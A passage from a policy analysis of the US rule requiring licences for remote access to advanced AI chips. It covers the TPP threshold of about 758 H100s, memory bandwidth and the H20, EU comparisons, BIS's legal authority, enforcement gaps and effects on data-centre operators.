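At 8 bits the H100 does twice as many operations of half the length, so the result is the same. A licence is necessary only above 12 million, and 12 million divided by 15,832 is 757.96, so 758 is the smallest number of H100s that needs one. This agrees with TechCrunch's figure of about 750, as relayed by The Vanguard USA.

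| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million | Their combined memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 | 2,540 TB a second |
| H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 3,640 TB a second |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 2,670 TB a second |

For GB200s, which are slightly faster than B200s, the threshold is just over four 72-chip racks. INF Tech's 32 racks in Jakarta have about 92 million TPP, more than seven times the threshold. WilmerHale calls the threshold low, since the AI Diffusion Rule let a buyer import more than twice as much each year without a licence.

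It is less clear whether the threshold applies to each restricted company separately or to all of an operator's restricted customers combined. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as applying to computing power for "a" restricted company, while Holland & Knight refers to such companies in the plural. If ten Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s from the same data centre, the operator is far below the threshold if they are counted separately and above it if they are counted together.

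The threshold cluster of 758 H100s is small by the standards of a large AI company. It fills 95 servers, draws about 1.1 MW and would have cost $15.6 million a year to rent at the March 2026 contract price. But at the efficiency of DeepSeek's service in February 2025, it would produce about 70 billion tokens a day and have some 38,000 replies in progress at any moment. That would be enough for 32 million people if each received text for 100 seconds a day and use were spread evenly.

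At OpenAI's ratio of 1,150 users per H100-equivalent, the cluster would serve only about 870,000 users. OpenAI may run larger models, and it also has to keep spare capacity for busy hours and generates images and video. The lower figure is the safer estimate for a service running a leading model, and the higher one for a basic chat service running a model like DeepSeek-V3.

The cluster could also run software agents. With a trillion-weight model and 200 agents on each pair of servers, as in the stolen-model example, 94 servers could run 9,400 agents around the clock. The cluster would also have some use for training. DeepSeek reported using 2.79 million chip-hours to train V3, which 758 such chips could provide in about five months.

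A fixed threshold will allow more inference over time. In the LMSYS tests, a GB200 generated 4.8 times as many tokens as an H100 but has about 2.5 times the TPP, so it produced almost twice as many tokens per unit of TPP. Better software has the same effect without new hardware.

TPP is also awkward to apply to an API. A customer who rents 100 chips can use only those chips, but a host that batches requests may process a Chinese customer's prompt on hundreds of chips, alongside prompts from a hundred other customers. Counting all of those chips would put almost any large host over the limit, while counting only the customer's share of the work would require records of how busy each chip was.

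### Memory bandwidth and the H20

TPP measures arithmetic, but the speed of generating tokens depends mainly on memory bandwidth. This difference was central to the dispute over the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for China after the October 2023 rule. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, about 15% of the H100's, which kept it below the limits. But its memory delivers 4 TB a second, about 20% more than the H100's 3.35 TB.

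The cost formula for a dense model shows how much this matters. At 8 bits, the H20 does 296 trillion operations a second, so its efficient batch size is

b* = 296 / (2 × 4) = 37,

compared with about 300 for the H100. A lone user with a short prompt gets tokens about 20% faster from an H20. The H20 keeps up with the H100 until about 44 people share it. With 300 users, it takes almost seven times as long per token, and it is also nearly seven times slower at processing prompts.

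The H20 is therefore poorly suited to training and to serving many users at the lowest cost. It works well for quick replies, small batches of requests and long conversations, where reading the KV cache takes most of the time. Critics who called the chip weak and those who called it dangerous could both cite correct figures.

In December 2024 the US government restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind used in AI chips. Until then, controls on AI hardware had concentrated on processors, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*. In April 2025 Nvidia told investors that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or its speed of connection to other chips. The government reversed its position in July and agreed to grant licences.

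Under the January 2026 rule on sales to China, a chip qualifies for case-by-case review only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB a second. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,832 and bandwidth of 4,800 GB a second. The B200 exceeds both limits.

The threshold for remote access went back to using TPP alone, so an H200 counts the same as an H100, as it does in counts of H100-equivalents, despite having 43% higher memory bandwidth. The H20 may not count at all, because the November rule covers a category of chips whose limits Nvidia designed the H20 to avoid. A rule aimed at inference would also have to count bandwidth or, better, the number of tokens a cluster can produce, but that number changes with the model and the software. TPP is more practical because anyone can look it up on a data sheet.

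### The European approach

The European Union's AI Act also has a computing threshold, but it is based on the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. If the total exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. At the 34% utilisation assumed earlier for training runs, 758 H100s would take about 15 months to reach that total.

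Inference counts toward the total only when it helps to build a model, for example by generating training text. A developer therefore does not cross the threshold by serving more customers, though the European Commission may consider the number of users when it decides whether to classify a model as a systemic risk. The duties fall on the developer, wherever it rents its machines, and a cloud company does not take them on by supplying chips.

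The US rule is meant to let the United States stop certain customers from using its technology, while European cloud policy reflects governments' worry that someone else could cut off their users. In October 2025 the European Commission published a Cloud Sovereignty Framework for its own purchases. It rates cloud services on factors such as which country's law applies to the provider, who controls its operations and where its hardware and software come from. The Commission has also announced a Cloud and AI Development Act, intended to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. From January 2027, the EU Data Act, which is already in force, will bar cloud companies from charging customers for switching to a competitor.

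Easier switching helps a customer whose provider raises prices or closes an account, but a European data centre is still subject to US export law because that law applies to the chips. A French company could own its building, employ only Europeans and host only French models, and still need the US government's permission to rent 800 H100s to a Chinese customer. To avoid that, it would need accelerators that do not depend on US technology, and few are available.

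### Legal authority

The most basic objection to the rule is that Congress has not given BIS the power to regulate a service. BIS held for 17 years that renting out computing capacity was not an export, then asked Congress for a law to change that. WilmerHale finds it notable that BIS acted without such a law and considers it unclear whether current law supports the whole rule.

BIS can reply that it still regulates hardware. The licence is for exporting or transferring a chip, and export law has long allowed the government to restrict goods because of how the buyer will use them. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA. This is a good answer for new shipments, but a weaker one for a chip that arrived legally years ago and stays in its rack while a different customer logs in, because calling that a "transfer" goes well beyond the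 word's usual meaning.

BIS also claims some of these rentals were already illegal. The 2023 rule requires a licence for exports "for an entity" based in China. BIS now says this wording has always covered cases in which a Chinese company was the exclusive or main remote user of a data centre, meaning it used more than half of the computing power. It advises companies that broke the rule to report themselves.

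On that reading, INF Tech's arrangement in Jakarta may have required a licence from the start. But *BIS Buys a New Toaster* points out that the 2023 text did not mention remote use, and Morrison Foerster calls the claims about past deployments contestable. BIS's conduct also counts against that reading. In May 2025 it described training models for Chinese companies in foreign data centres as a warning sign of military use, which would be a strange description if it considered such training generally illegal.

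Companies may find it hard to test these questions in court, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from the usual procedure for challenging regulations. They could still argue that BIS had acted entirely outside its powers or violated the constitution. Many will prefer to apply for a licence, since a supplier that depends on BIS's approval for future exports has good reason not to sue it.

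### Enforcement

The rule is much easier to enforce against training than against inference, which a company can divide among separate providers. If a Chinese company rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres, none of them would exceed the threshold, but the company would have three times as many chips as DeepSeek's whole service used at its peak. This would not be evasion if the providers were independent.

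Customers can also lie about who owns them. Resellers got past Anthropic's restrictions on China even though Anthropic could read the prompts. A company renting out machines has less information about its customers, and the chip supplier has to rely on what that company reports.

The licence requirement also appears to leave a gap inside the United States. It applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it does not seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. The identity checks proposed in 2024 would have applied to US cloud companies, and the Remote Access Security Act could close the gap by making remote access subject to control.

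Supporters of the rule can point out that it does not depend on catching every customer. A data centre with thousands of Nvidia chips needs spare parts and, within a few years, newer chips. Nvidia and the server makers can refuse to deliver if the operator does not answer their questions, and the presumption of knowledge gives them a strong reason to ask. The US government has also threatened to impose import restrictions and further chip limits on countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia's trade minister announced in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

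These measures should work reasonably well against an arrangement like INF Tech's, with 32 new racks in one place and a single Chinese tenant. They will be less effective against many small rentals. Even a successful ban would leave Chinese companies with the chips they have at home, including Huawei's, so they could still serve their users, but at a higher cost.

### Lost business

Data-centre owners in Southeast Asia stand to lose some of the customers they built for. Chip suppliers face more paperwork, and foreign buyers learn that the US government can restrict a chip's use years after the sale. Some buyers may turn to Chinese suppliers, which would reduce US influence in the long run.

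During the 2026 shortage, when even Google rents chips from SpaceX, an operator that has to turn away a Chinese tenant can probably limit its immediate loss by finding another. A new tenant may not help an operator whose loans depend on one long contract, and replacements will be harder to find if supply catches up with demand. The operator also cannot tell its lenders whether it will get a licence, because BIS decides case by case.

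In Malaysia or Brazil, a local cloud company now needs a licence to receive advanced chips even if all its customers are local hospitals, but Microsoft or Amazon can receive the same chips for a data centre in the same country if the supplier files a monthly report. A rule directed at Chinese customers thus gives US cloud companies an advantage over local ones in five countries. That could leave an even larger share of the world's computing capacity with the companies that already own most of it.
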